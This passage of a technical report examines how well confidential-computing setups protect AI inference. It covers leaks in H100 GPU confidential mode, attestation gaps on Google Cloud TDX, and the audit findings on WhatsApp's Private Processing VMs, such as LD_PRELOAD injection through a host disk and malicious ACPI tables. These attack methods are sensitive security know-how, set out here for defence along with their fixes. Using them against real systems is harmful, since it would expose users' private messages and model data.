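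| Commands to the GSP | Message headers and positions in the queue | Which command the GSP handles next |
| Small memory transfers | Timing, which hints at size | Nothing found |
| Memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault | Nothing found |
| Unified memory | The queue that sets up the system | Where SEC2 looks for its next commands |
| Memory wiping | The commands and the "finished" signals | The "finished" signals |
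| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

### Management commands and their headers

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP, for example to set up a resource, and the GSP sends back results and event notices. Both put messages in queues in shared memory. The team logged all this traffic and used NVIDIA's development kit to obtain the codes for 1,588 types of command.

Each message has a header and a payload. The driver encrypts the payload, which contains the command and its parameters, and the GSP encrypts its replies in the same way. The headers stay in plaintext and include a sequence number, a checksum and the number of queue slots the message takes up. Each queue also has an unencrypted header, which records where the next message will be read and written.

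A host has to find these queues among many gigabytes of memory, but an unencrypted table lists their addresses. The table is easy to recognise because its first entry is its own address. The team found it and read the headers from the hypervisor.

A host that watches the queues can count the commands and see when the driver sends them. According to Gu and colleagues, it can also identify a command's type "with high accuracy" when the message takes up more than one slot, presumably because few commands are that long. The host can't read the parameters.

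The team also warn that the host could change the read and write positions, which might make the GSP skip commands, repeat them or handle them out of order. This would be more serious than watching, because the customer's software would no longer control what the GPU does.

However, a memory dump in the slides by Gu and colleagues suggests that such an attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed. The message shown has the sequence number 2,186, which also appears in the field for additional authenticated data. AES-GCM doesn't encrypt that field, but its authentication tag covers it, so the host can't alter the number without the key. If the GSP also checks that each number follows the last, it should reject a repeated or misplaced command. The host could then do little more than stall the GPU, which it can already do with a reset.

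### Small transfers and memory faults

The kernel driver sometimes needs to read or write a small amount of GPU memory for its own purposes. The firewall blocks direct access, so the driver has the GSP copy the data, which passes through the staging buffer encrypted.

Gu and colleagues recorded every such transfer during the life of one VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the command took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed the commands could tell large transfers from small ones. The team measured these times with their logging code, and a host watching from outside might get a less clear signal.

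These transfers can't have included the weights of a large model. At 4,096 bytes each, the 3,941 writes would total about 16 megabytes, while the weights take up tens of gigabytes. The timing leak reveals something about the driver's housekeeping. The team suggests closing it by making every command take the same time or by adding random delays.

Memory faults, which occur when a program on the GPU tries to use an address that isn't valid or isn't available yet, reveal even less. The GSP encrypts a report of each fault and leaves it in shared memory for the driver. It also moves a pointer to signal each new report, and the driver reads this pointer through one of the control registers that the firewall leaves open. The host can read the pointer too, so it can count the faults and see when they happen.

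To test this route, the team wrote a program that deliberately caused faults. They rate the risk as low because faults are rare in normal use. A program that relied on faults to load data on demand would reveal more about its activity, but still not the data itself.

### How the GPU receives its work queues

Unified virtual memory lets a program use one set of addresses for the server's memory and the GPU's memory. A driver moves data between the two as needed. On an ordinary server, this driver writes commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address to a queue and advances a pointer to signal new work. When the GPU finishes, it increases a counter called a semaphore, which the driver checks.

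A hostile host could interfere with the queues and pointers if they stayed in shared memory, so NVIDIA moved them into the GPU's protected region. The driver can't write there directly, so it needs a trusted helper to set up the first queues.

The driver leaves a set of signed commands in the staging buffer. SEC2 checks the signature and creates 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. In each pair, one channel launches work and the other tracks its progress.

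From then on, the driver encrypts its commands before putting them in the staging buffer. The launching channel alternates between decrypting the next set of commands into protected memory and running them. The tracking channel then advances the launching channel's pointer by two places, so it is ready to decrypt again. The copy engines also encrypt the semaphores that report when the work is done. Gu and colleagues found nothing sensitive in plaintext during this later stage.

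The weakness is in the SEC2 queue used for setup. The driver signs the commands in the queue but doesn't encrypt them, because they are standard instructions that contain no secrets. The queue itself, its pointer and its semaphore are neither signed nor encrypted. A host could change the pointer so that SEC2 looked for commands elsewhere, but it could not sign its own commands, so SEC2 should refuse to run them. The team count this as a confirmed leak of queue information and a possible, limited threat to the GPU's correct operation.

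### When the host can forge a "finished" signal

When a program frees GPU memory, old data may still be in it. In confidential mode the driver has SEC2 overwrite the memory with zeros before anything else uses it. This happens while the VM is running and is separate from the wipe that follows a reset.

The driver splits a large block of memory into smaller pieces and signs the commands to wipe each one. SEC2 checks the signature, wipes the piece and signals that it has finished. The host can read the commands, because the driver doesn't encrypt them, but can't change them without invalidating the signature. By watching them, the host could see when the service was freeing memory, and probably how much. A server that reserved all its memory at startup would reveal little this way.

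The "finished" signals have no protection, because SEC2 can't encrypt and has no key for messages to the driver. Gu and colleagues warn that a host could manipulate these signals. They don't describe the consequences, but the driver might then treat memory as empty while it still held the old data.

The data would still be inside the protected region, where the host can't read it. The more likely victim would be a user who shared the VM with others, if another program in that VM received the memory and read the leftover data. A service that ran only one trusted program in each VM would avoid this. The next customer of the same GPU should also be safe, because the wipe at a reset doesn't depend on these signals.

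### The closed route that carries prompts and weights

The prompt, the weights and the answer all travel through CUDA, so this route matters most to someone sending a question about warfarin. It is also the route Gu and colleagues were least able to examine, because CUDA's own driver handles these transfers with little help from the open-source modules, and NVIDIA does not publish that driver's code.

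The team wrote a small CUDA program that reserved memory, copied data to the GPU and ran a computation. They watched CUDA request keys from the kernel driver and pass them to OpenSSL. CUDA received keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines, in each case the set meant for ordinary programs. CUDA can therefore encrypt its traffic, but the test didn't establish whether it encrypts everything it should.

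They then listed five things that CUDA has to protect:

- the user's data, including prompts and weights
- the compiled program that the GPU runs
- the arguments for each run of that program
- the launch settings, such as how many copies of the program to run in parallel
- the queues and signals that coordinate the work

They call their account of how NVIDIA protects these "reasoned speculation". They expect CUDA to encrypt the first two with the copy engines' keys, because both are large. They suggest that SEC2 might fetch and decrypt the arguments and launch settings, and that the queues are either encrypted or inside the protected region, as they are for unified memory.

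Later evidence from a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, supports the first of these guesses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a test in which the GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes of data back to the CPU. A probe on OpenSSL counted 17,505 decryptions, covering 8.44 gibibytes. The VM was therefore decrypting about as much data as the GPU sent, which means the GPU had encrypted it first. Each decryption covered about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the staging buffers.

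The probe doesn't show whether the H100 leaves smaller items, such as launch settings, in plaintext, and neither does any public test. Even without the data, an attacker who could read the launch settings would learn how large each computation is, and might use that to estimate the length of a prompt or work out the structure of a secret model.

### Whether any of this exposes a prompt

None of the findings reveals the text of a prompt or an answer, or the value of any weight. The study includes no attempt to reconstruct prompts from headers or timing. Its findings contradict the broad claim that everything on the PCIe link is encrypted, but not NVIDIA's narrower promise in its 2024 release notes that "code and data will be confidential".

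The host gains a better view of the service's activity. It can tell when the service is starting up, when the driver is busy and when programs are freeing memory. The host could see some of this anyway, because it carries the network traffic and can see how much encrypted data moves through the staging buffer. For the warfarin question, the host could learn that somebody sent a request at a certain time and perhaps roughly how long it was. This could matter more to a company that wants to hide how much it uses a model.

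The possible manipulations are harder to dismiss, because a GPU that behaves incorrectly might expose data indirectly. But each would still have to get past a signature check or the firewall around the protected region, and nobody has publicly shown that any of them can.

Data can be more directly exposed when a model is too large for one H100 and several GPUs share the work, exchanging intermediate results over NVLink. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe setting lets a confidential VM use several H100s, but Gu and colleagues note that it encrypts traffic over PCIe and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. An attacker who could tap the NVLink cables or the switches between the GPUs might therefore read data computed from a prompt. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes the same gap and the alternative, which is to send the data through the host in encrypted form. A user judging how well an H100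 service protects a prompt therefore needs to know how many GPUs it uses to answer one.

### NVIDIA's response and later drivers

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA does not appear to have responded publicly. As of 31 August 2026, it had not named any of the study's authors in the 2025 and 2026 entries of its list thanking people who report security problems. That doesn't show that NVIDIA rejected the report, since a company may regard readable headers as a known limit of its design rather than a flaw that needs a patch.

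Earlier versions of the driver signed the commands to wipe memory with the same key that the kernel drivers used for their other work with SEC2. Newer versions have two keys just for wiping, one for signing and one for encryption. According to the 2026 version of the study, the driver uses only the signing key so far. The team suspect NVIDIA plans to use the other key to encrypt the commands. That would hide the commands from the host, but it would not protect the "finished" signals, because SEC2 would still be unable to encrypt its replies.

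The 2026 version still describes the other exposures as present. According to NVIDIA's notes for driver 590, which it cites, both the H100 and its successor still exchange encrypted data with the VM through staging buffers. As long as they do, NVIDIA's programmers must decide whether to protect each header, pointer and signal, and anything they overlook stays readable.

The exact results may not hold for a current H100. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for driver 580, from August 2025, require firmware 96.00.D9 or later for confidential mode, which is much newer than the version the team tested. Newer firmware could leave more or fewer than 1,042 fields open to the host, and no published scan gives the current number.

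## Google Cloud: how much of the boot a customer could verify

The H100's protections depend on the driver and the server program in the confidential VM, but the GPU's signed report covers neither. The customer has to check them through the CPU's evidence. This is hard on a rented machine, because the cloud company supplies some of the software that starts the VM.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt to verify the boot on Google Cloud. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, had early access to machines with H100 GPUs and Intel processors that support TDX. It finished the public version of its report on 25 April 2025. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, these machines entered public preview the same day and became generally available on 31 July, so the findings predate the general release.

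### The registers in a TDX quote

The TDX module is Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. It manages confidential VMs and keeps their measurements in registers. When a customer asks for evidence, the VM gets a report from the module. The quoting enclave, an Intel program outside the VM, then signs the report, and the signed version is called a quote.

The table shows what each field of the quote covers. The entries for MRTD and the four RTMRs follow Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, as of May 2026, and the other two follow CENSUS.

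| Field | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | The TDX module itself |
| MRTD | The virtual firmware, the first code that runs in the VM |
| RTMR[0] | The firmware's configuration, including Secure Boot settings and the host's description of the virtual hardware |
| RTMR[1] | The boot loader, which finds and starts the kernel |
| RTMR[2] | The kernel and its command line |
| RTMR[3] | Anything the customer's own software chooses to add |
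| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the VM supplies, such as a verifier's random number |

MRTD can't change once the VM has started. The RTMRs (runtime measurement registers) start at zero and are updated by chained hashing during boot.

The TDX module measures only the firmware. The firmware measures the boot loader, which measures the kernel, so each measurement is only as reliable as the software that took it. Malicious firmware could record the hash of a harmless boot loader and then start a different one.

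### Predicting the values

CENSUS tried to predict the register values for a system it had built itself. It downloaded the Ubuntu 24.04 cloud image and made a unified kernel image, a single executable that holds the kernel, its command line and the initial file system (a small set of files that Linux loads into memory at startup). It ran this image in a confidential VM and compared the registers in the quote with its predictions.

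To find the expected values, CENSUS used the VM's event log, which lists every item measured during the boot and its hash. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, a verifier replays such a log by starting a simulated register at zero, adding the logged hashes in order, and checking that the result equals the real register.

| Field | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| RTMR[1] | Matched exactly |
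| RTMR[2] and RTMR[3] | Still zero |
| RTMR[0] | Not computed |
| MRTD | Reproduced with Google's tool, but without the firmware's full source code |
| MRSEAM | Accepted without reproducing it |

CENSUS concludes that customers can reliably compute baseline values in advance. The exact match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the expected values came from the VM's own log, so the match shows only that the log and the register agree. To confirm that the intended image ran, a customer would also have to hash a copy of the image on a trusted machine and find that hash in the log.

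### Putting the command line under attestation

The kernel command line is a string of options that Linux reads as it starts. Some options switch off security features, and one sets the first program Linux runs. An attacker who can change the command line may therefore be able to take over a VM even if its kernel is genuine.

In an ordinary boot on Google Cloud, the boot loader records the kernel and the command line in RTMR[2]. CENSUS's test had no separate boot loader. The firmware loaded the unified kernel image directly, hashed the whole file and recorded the hash in RTMR[1]. The file includes the command line, so changing one character of the command line would change RTMR[1].

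RTMR[2] held zeros whatever the command line was, so a customer who followed Google's table and checked only that register would have learned nothing from it. CENSUS says this is normal when a unified kernel image starts without a boot loader. Launchpad's *TDX*, an Ubuntu bug entry from April 2024, suggests another reason. When firmware starts the kernel directly, the kernel's own start-up code has to measure the command line and the initial file system. One of the listed fixes makes this code write to the TDX registers only when it finds no TPM. Google's VMs have a virtual TPM, so the code probably recorded its measurements there.

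Google Cloud said in June 2026 that the hypervisor manages the virtual TPM. A customer who distrusts the host therefore can't rely on the TPM. The unified kernel image avoids the problem because the firmware records the whole file in a register that the TDX module protects.

The method works only if the kernel ignores any command line from outside the image. CENSUS does not report testing whether it does. The image also does not include the VM's main disk, where the GPU driver and the server program are usually stored. In CENSUS's environment, a script installed the drivers when the VM first started, so a hash of the boot image probably would not have covered them.

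CENSUS suggests closing this gap with tools such as dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes when a program reads the block. The tree has a single root hash. If the measured command line contains that hash, and the initial file system does not continue without it, RTMR[1] indirectly covers the whole disk.

### The host's settings in RTMR[0]

CENSUS did not try to predict RTMR[0], which it describes as harder to reproduce. One reason, according to a Google reply in the support thread *Open source OVMF binaries*, is that the host passes the firmware a list of memory ranges that varies with the size of the machine, so the same image produces different values on different machines. According to the same reply, Google made no specific guarantees about any of the RTMR values as of May 2025.

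RTMR[0] covers the Secure Boot settings, so a customer who ignores it loses a way to check them. With Secure Boot on, the VM loads only boot software and drivers with an approved signature. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommended Secure Boot as the way to make sure that the GPU driver is official. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session even if the GPU's own report looked correct.

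A customer who relies on Secure Boot therefore needs proof that it is on. The customer can replay the event log, confirm that the result matches the value in the quote, and then read the log's Secure Boot entries, without having to predict the whole register.

### Firmware that customers can download but not rebuild

Google writes and manages the firmware behind MRTD. In *gce-tcb-verifier*, deeglaze, the main developer of Google's checking tool, describes the firmware as Google's fork of EDK2, an open-source firmware toolkit. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes how a customer can look up the MRTD value in a public store and download a statement that Google has signed for that value. The customer can also download the firmware and hash it.

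Google did not publish the firmware's source code. When asked in the support thread whether customers could rebuild the firmware, Google answered "Not currently". A customer objected that this meant trusting Google's firmware, when confidential computing was supposed to shift trust to the hardware maker. Google replied that its signature at least shows that customers are getting an official release, not a one-off version made to attack them.

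That helps against an intruder or employee who can change a host but can't get firmware signed, though not against someone who controls Google's signing process or against an accidental flaw in an official release. A skilled customer could reverse-engineer the downloaded file, but repeating that for every update would be slow. The firmware also records the first entries in RTMR[0] and RTMR[1], so if it had a back door, the match that CENSUS found could be meaningless.

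By July 2024, Intel was already listing source code for the TDX module with instructions for reproducible builds, for versions going back to August 2022. Intel's *tdx-module* also states that users can reproduce the official binary. CENSUS was therefore too pessimistic in reporting that Intel offered no official way to rebuild the module and check its hash. CENSUS also rebuilt the quoting enclave, and the result matched Intel's signed version.

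Published source code makes flaws easier to find, but the customer still has to get the fixed version. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a review of the module that found five vulnerabilities, which Intel patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. Google announced vulnerabilities in TDX firmware on 10 February and 11 August 2026. A verifier therefore needs to reject outdated versions, as with the GPU's firmware.

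### The GPU's "ready" state

The H100 accepts work only after software in the VM sets it to "ready", which CENSUS had to do after every reboot. CENSUS calls this ready state a practical safeguard, but notes that it has no technical definition and does not appear in the GPU's attestation report.

A successful check of the GPU's report does not set the state automatically. As of May 2026, NVIDIA said the user or the customer's management software must set it. On 17 July 2026, Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* gave a single command for setting the state and no attestation step before it. A start-up script that ran only this command would skip the GPU check.

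This makes the state weak evidence for a remote user. A "ready" state shows only that some software in the VM has allowed the GPU to work, perhaps without good reason. If the GPU isn't ready, the warfarin question goes unanswered and nothing leaks. Intel's (2026) sample results, published on 16 June, include the GPU's debugging status, driver version and many other checks, but still no "ready" state. CENSUS's test server read the state from inside the VM, which is useful to a customer who has verified the server's code.

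### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

Intel runs a checking service called Trust Authority, which can examine a TDX quote and a GPU report together. In April 2025 the joint check did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two kinds of evidence itself:

1. The customer's program sends a random number to a server program in the VM.
2. The server creates a new key pair and certificate. It requests a quote that contains the random number and a hash of the certificate.
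3. The customer checks the quote's signature, the register values, the random number and the hash.
4. The customer opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
5. The server checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in the development setting and is ready. It generates another random number, attests the GPU and returns the result.
6. The customer checks the result against a policy and sends the work over the same connection.

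The certificate ties the connection to the VM that produced the quote. The link to the GPU is weaker, because neither the quote nor the GPU's report identifies the other device. The customer has to trust the server program to attest the GPU it will use. The server also chooses the random number for the GPU check, so the customer depends on it to show that the GPU's report is new. If the quote does not cover the server program, an altered program could pass along a report from another GPU.

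### Relying on the vendors' checking services

Trust Authority returns a signed token, so the customer does not have to examine the quote directly. CENSUS warns that the customer must still compare the token with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's online service instead of the hardware. During testing, the team found a bug that showed how this could go wrong and reported it to Intel.

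According to Intel's *What's new* (2025), Trust Authority by default issues a token even if the VM fails the customer's policy. The token lists which policies passed and which failed, so a program that treated any valid token as approval would accept a VM that had failed. In April 2024, Intel added an option to withhold the token when a policy fails, but customers have to turn it on.

Customers can avoid Trust Authority by downloading Intel's certificates and revocation lists and checking the quote themselves, as CENSUS also did, but they still have to trust Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel could sign a false quote that passes every signature check. CENSUS considers this unlikely. NVIDIA, by contrast, says it destroys its copies of the H100's identity keys.

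Intel Trust Authority depends on NVIDIA to verify GPUs. As of June 2026, it normally forwarded the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's checking service, and if that service was down, the customer got no token. Intel also offered a local checker, but it still needed NVIDIA's reference manifests and certificate status. A failure at NVIDIA could therefore stop a cautious customer from starting work, even if the GPU and VM were running normally.

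A similar problem arises in storing the decryption key for the disk, which may hold a model's weights. CENSUS describes two options. An outside key server can check the VM's evidence before releasing the key, and can refuse to release it later. Or the VM can seal the key in its virtual TPM so that only the same software can recover it. CENSUS recommends the virtual TPM to customers who want few outside dependencies. But on Google Cloud the hypervisor manages the virtual TPM, so sealing the key there would presumably mean trusting the host again.

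### Changes after April 2025

Some of the checks became easier in June 2025, when Intel added reference values for Google's firmware to Trust Authority and began updating them automatically. Intel also released a ready-made policy that covers the firmware, boot loader and operating system. The reference values still come from Google, so they save work but don't make the firmware easier to inspect.

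That summer, Young and Lugani announced the general release of the H100 machines in *From clicks to clusters* and wrote that the RTMRs "are now populated" for VMs with TDX. They don't explain what had changed, and CENSUS had already found a value in RTMR[1] in April. On 20 June 2025, remote attestation stopped working in TDX VMs that ran Ubuntu 25.04, and Google advised customers to go back to 24.04.

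By August 2026, Google was also putting a hash of each VM's project, zone and instance number into its quote. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that this prevents someone from substituting another VM's quote. Google supplies the identity, so the check is more useful against outsiders than against Google.

Progress on evidence covering the VM and GPU together is harder to establish. Intel's June 2026 documentation describes joint checks for TDX and the H100 with "certain" cloud companies, but doesn't specify whether Google is one of them. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reported in July that Confidential Space, Google's service for running a program on a locked-down confidential VM, had gained general support for both Trust Authority and H100-generation GPUs. For ordinary confidential VMs, Google's September instructions still treated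 the GPU check as a separate step. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for a single result covering the VM and its GPUs, but was written for Microsoft's Azure.

The September instructions also warned that GPU attestation could fail because the measurement at index 9 did not match its reference value. Google and NVIDIA were working on a fix. Until then, customers had to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM did not help. A customer can't tell from the mismatch alone whether this known fault or a real change to the GPU caused it, so the VM should receive no prompts until a new check passes.

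## WhatsApp's confidential VMs: boot inputs left out of the evidence

A Google Cloud customer chooses most of the software in a VM and can examine the evidence directly. For WhatsApp's summaries of group chats, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, writes the VM's software, owns the server and controls the hypervisor. Users rely on the WhatsApp app, which Meta also writes, to check the evidence automatically.

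Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025) introduced Private Processing as an optional way to use AI on messages without letting Meta or anyone else read them. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can read them. A language model on a server has to work on unencrypted text, so Meta runs the model in confidential VMs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

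The phone connects to a VM called the Orchestrator, and the app checks this VM's attestation before sending any messages. The Orchestrator forwards the messages to a second VM, where a language model on an H100 summarizes them. A third VM, with its own H100, checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The phone never connects to the last two VMs, so the Orchestrator has to check their attestation.

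### Two audits in 2025

Meta hired two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to review Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits reported its results in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group reported its results in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
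| Main review | 3 to 28 February 2025 | First half of 2025 |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus five engineer-days on the fixes | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 28 | 21 |
| Ratings | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| Outcome | 16 resolved, 4 partially resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |

Trail of Bits read the source code and started the VMs under modified hypervisors and with altered boot files. NCC Group relied mainly on the source code, with some tests on development machines. Neither company reviewed AMD's or NVIDIA's parts of the system, and Meta was still changing its own parts during the reviews.

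The ratings are not directly comparable because Trail of Bits rates a problem's severity separately from the difficulty of exploiting it, while NCC Group combines the two in one score.

Four of the eight high-severity findings concern unmeasured boot inputs, the VM images or the public log of those images. The other four concern replayed attestation reports, false patch levels, processors that might not be Meta's, and GPUs whose attestation the VMs never checked. The findings describe what a hostile insider could have done. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could already read messages on its servers.

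### What AMD's launch measurement covers

An AMD processor records the starting state of a VM in a single value, the launch digest. The hypervisor places the VM's first pages in memory, and the Secure Processor, a small separate core on the chip, hashes them one after another before the VM runs. In simplified form,

$$D_i = H(D_{i-1} \,\|\, H(p_i) \,\|\, a_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the content of page $i$ and $a_i$ is information about the page, such as its address. The Secure Processor puts the final value in the attestation report and signs the report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware versions.

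Unlike Intel's TDX, SEV-SNP has no registers that software can add to during boot, so nothing the VM loads later can change the launch digest. To protect a later component, the measured software has to check it against a hash that the digest already covers.

This matters for the kernel because WhatsApp's hosts boot it directly, without a separate boot loader. The hypervisor, here the open-source program QEMU, passes the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel command line to the firmware as separate items. None of them is in the pages that the Secure Processor hashes.

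QEMU can solve this by placing a table of three hashes, one for each item, in the firmware's memory before launch. The launch digest then covers the table, and the firmware checks each item against its hash. If a host swaps the initial file system but leaves the table alone, the firmware finds a mismatch and stops the boot. If the host also changes the table, the launch digest changes and the WhatsApp app should refuse to connect.

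With the table in place, the digest covers the firmware directly and the kernel, initial file system and command line through their hashes. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, lists exactly these four. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the same coverage in 2025. They add that WhatsApp's VMs start with an identity block, an AMD feature that holds the expected digest and some rules for running the VM. The rules forbid the host from debugging the VM or moving it to another machine, and they appear in the attestation report.

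### How a command line escapes measurement

The table of hashes is optional in QEMU. If the operator leaves it out, the launch digest covers only the firmware, and the host can replace all three items without changing the digest. A narrower gap appears if the firmware checks the kernel and the initial file system but accepts any command line.Either gap would let the host weaken a genuine kernel by choosing its options:

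| What an option controls | What a hostile host could do with it |
|---|---|
| The first program Linux runs | Start a program of its choice with full privileges |
| The root hash for checking the disk | Make the VM accept an altered disk |
| Defences against Spectre | Switch them off |
| Early boot messages | Send them to a serial port that the host can read |

How much of this works depends on the VM. WhatsApp's VMs keep the hash for the main file system inside the initial file system, so a new command line alone would not replace the hash. Hess and colleagues also found that the kernel's build settings stopped it from printing early boot messages to the serial port.

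The Spectre defences would have been easier to remove. Spectre is a family of attacks that recover secrets from traces left when a processor runs instructions ahead of time. Hess and colleagues found these defences missing from WhatsApp's VMs, and Meta fixed this by adding options to the command line. A host that could edit the command line could therefore undo the fix without changing the kernel.

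Neither audit reports that WhatsApp's command line was left unmeasured. Hess and colleagues recommended building the command line and the initial file system into the kernel image, so that a single hash would cover all three. CENSUS used the same idea on Google Cloud. Meta kept the three separate, and its 2026 white paper describes how the company modified the boot loader to take them and their hashes from QEMU.

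The gaps that the auditors did find were in other things that the host supplies as a VM starts.

### Environment variables from the host's disk

Some of a VM's settings differ between machines, so Meta could not put them in a common image. The host supplied them on a small virtual disk, along with certificates and proofs from the public log. During start-up, the VM copied a fixed list of files from this disk. The launch digest did not cover the disk, and nothing else checked it.

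One file set environment variables, named values that Linux passes to a program when it starts. Most are harmless, but LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load an extra library into the program before the program's own code runs. A host that added this variable to the file could run its own code in the VM with full privileges. Hess and colleagues list this as TOB-WAPI-13 and rate it high.

The same disk also gave the attacker a way to get the malicious library into the VM. The VM copied every file whose name ended in ".json" from the folder for log proofs, without checking that it was a proof. In the scenario Hess and colleagues describe, a Meta engineer with access to the host disguises the library as a proof. The library then replaces the main service with an altered copy that sends users' messages out through the logs. The launch digest stays the same, so the app does not detect the change.

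Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variable names, which excludes LD_PRELOAD. Each value is limited to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Without a slash, a value cannot give the path to a file in another folder.

The copying script had a second flaw, TOB-WAPI-14. It separated file names with line breaks, but Linux allows line breaks inside names, so the script could treat one name as two and copy the second file to an unapproved location. Under WhatsApp's copying rule, the file could only land in the top folder, where it could do little harm, so Hess and colleagues rated the flaw informational. A slightly broader rule would have let the host overwrite system programs. Meta changed the separator and stopped using patterns to select files.

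Bakos Lang and colleagues examined the same file of environment variables in finding DKA, "Missing Configuration Parameters in Attestation Report". The finding concerns IP addresses, port numbers, job names and similar settings for Meta's internal network. It does not concern the kernel command line, which they describe elsewhere as verified. One of the settings, a task number, helped determine a port for traffic between the host and the VM. Because the attestation report did not cover the file, a host could change these settings without anyone noticing.

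NCC Group rated this finding low, but Trail of Bits rated its own finding about the same file high. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group considered what would happen if someone changed the file's intended settings, while Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits considered what else someone could put in the file. The number of high-severity findings in an audit therefore depends partly on which attacks the auditors consider.

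Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended making the VM's complete configuration verifiable through attestation. Meta did not do this, because the network settings can change quickly. Instead, the VM now requests them early in the boot and validates them before starting any service that uses them. NCC Group accepted this as a fix.

A host can therefore choose the addresses and ports without changing the evidence, but this gives it little advantage because it already carries all the VM's encrypted traffic.

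### Hardware descriptions that contain programs

ACPI tables describe a machine's hardware and how the operating system can control it. Some also contain small programs, which the Linux kernel runs while setting up devices. On a physical computer the tables come from the firmware, but in a VM the hypervisor can supply them.

QEMU could add tables to WhatsApp's VMs. The Secure Processor did not measure the memory holding these tables, so adding one left the launch digest unchanged. Hess and colleagues tested this by writing a table for a device that did not exist. The device's start-up routine wrote a marker value to a chosen address in the VM's memory. After starting the VM, the team found the marker at that address.

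Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the VM's own kernel runs the program and the CPU cannot detect that the instructions came from the host.

The published test wrote only one harmless value, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* warns that an attacker could use the same method to extract messages or encryption keys. To do that, the attacker would also have to find the data in memory and get it out of the VM. Still, being able to read and write any address is usually enough to take over a kernel, so the high rating for this finding, TOB-WAPI-17, seems justified.

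AMD already knew of the problem and recommended a virtual TPM that runs inside the VM at a higher privilege level than the kernel. Unlike the virtual TPM on Google Cloud, it would be out of the hypervisor's control. It could record the ACPI tables during boot so that they appear in the evidence.

Meta instead fixed the problem by replacing the VM's firmware with a boot loader based on Stage0, part of Google's open-source Project Oak, and adding the expected hash of the tables to the data that the launch digest covers. The boot loader checks QEMU's tables against this hash. The check fails if the host changes only the tables, and if the host also changes the expected hash, the launch digest changes and the app should reject it.

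The public log now indirectly covers the tables, but a hash does not reveal what a table contains. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended that Meta also publish the tables and the QEMU command that generates them.

### Ports and network cards that the VM did not need

A hypervisor can also attack a VM by adding virtual devices that exploit flaws in the VM's drivers. Drivers for ordinary computers rarely guard against this, because their developers assume they can trust the hardware.

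WhatsApp's VMs accepted several devices they did not need. Hess and colleagues listed the open input/output ports, which are numbered channels through which a processor exchanges data with devices. They found ports for a keyboard, a serial console and QEMU's configuration device, which passes files from the host to the VM. When software in a VM reads one of these ports, the hypervisor supplies the data.

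To show the danger, Hess and colleagues ran a program that took a file from the configuration device and wrote it to a chosen address in the VM's memory. This is weaker evidence than the ACPI test because they ran the program inside the VM with full privileges. The program simulated the last step of an attack but did not show how a host could make the VM take that step. They rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-22, medium.

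Meta changed the kernel to use only the ports on an explicit list and to allow the serial port only in debug mode. Hess and colleagues had pointed to a similar list in a version of Linux that Intel adapted for TDX.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found a related problem with network cards (finding PWB). The VMs were supposed to communicate only through a socket connection to the host. But if the hypervisor added a virtual network card, the VM's kernel detected it and switched it on. Although the card had no IP address, it could still send raw packets.

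In the VM that the team examined, the card had already sent 67,536 packets (about 10.7 mebibytes) and received none. Bakos Lang and colleagues do not explain what the packets contained. An idle Linux system automatically sends some packets to find out what is on the network, so these packets are not evidence of a leak.

A network card cannot read the VM's private memory, so it would not have exposed messages unless software inside the VM sent them. But it gave malicious code another way to send data out of the VM, and it gave the host another driver to attack. NCC Group rated the finding medium.

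Meta's fix was a rule that stops Linux from creating any network device whose name starts with "eth". Bakos Lang and colleagues had also asked Meta to block other unexpected devices, such as USB devices, but they mentioned only the network rule in their retest. Meta says that by October 2026 it had removed network interfaces from the base image and reduced the additional kernel modules to the GPU drivers. This is safer than a rule based on names because a device cannot exploit a driver that isn't installed.

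### The boot process in October 2026

Meta's white paper describes the present boot as a series of checks, each by software that an earlier step has already verified:

1. The Secure Processor computes the launch digest, which covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line.
2. The boot loader checks the ACPI tables and starts the kernel.
3. The initial file system compares the main file system with a hash that it carries.
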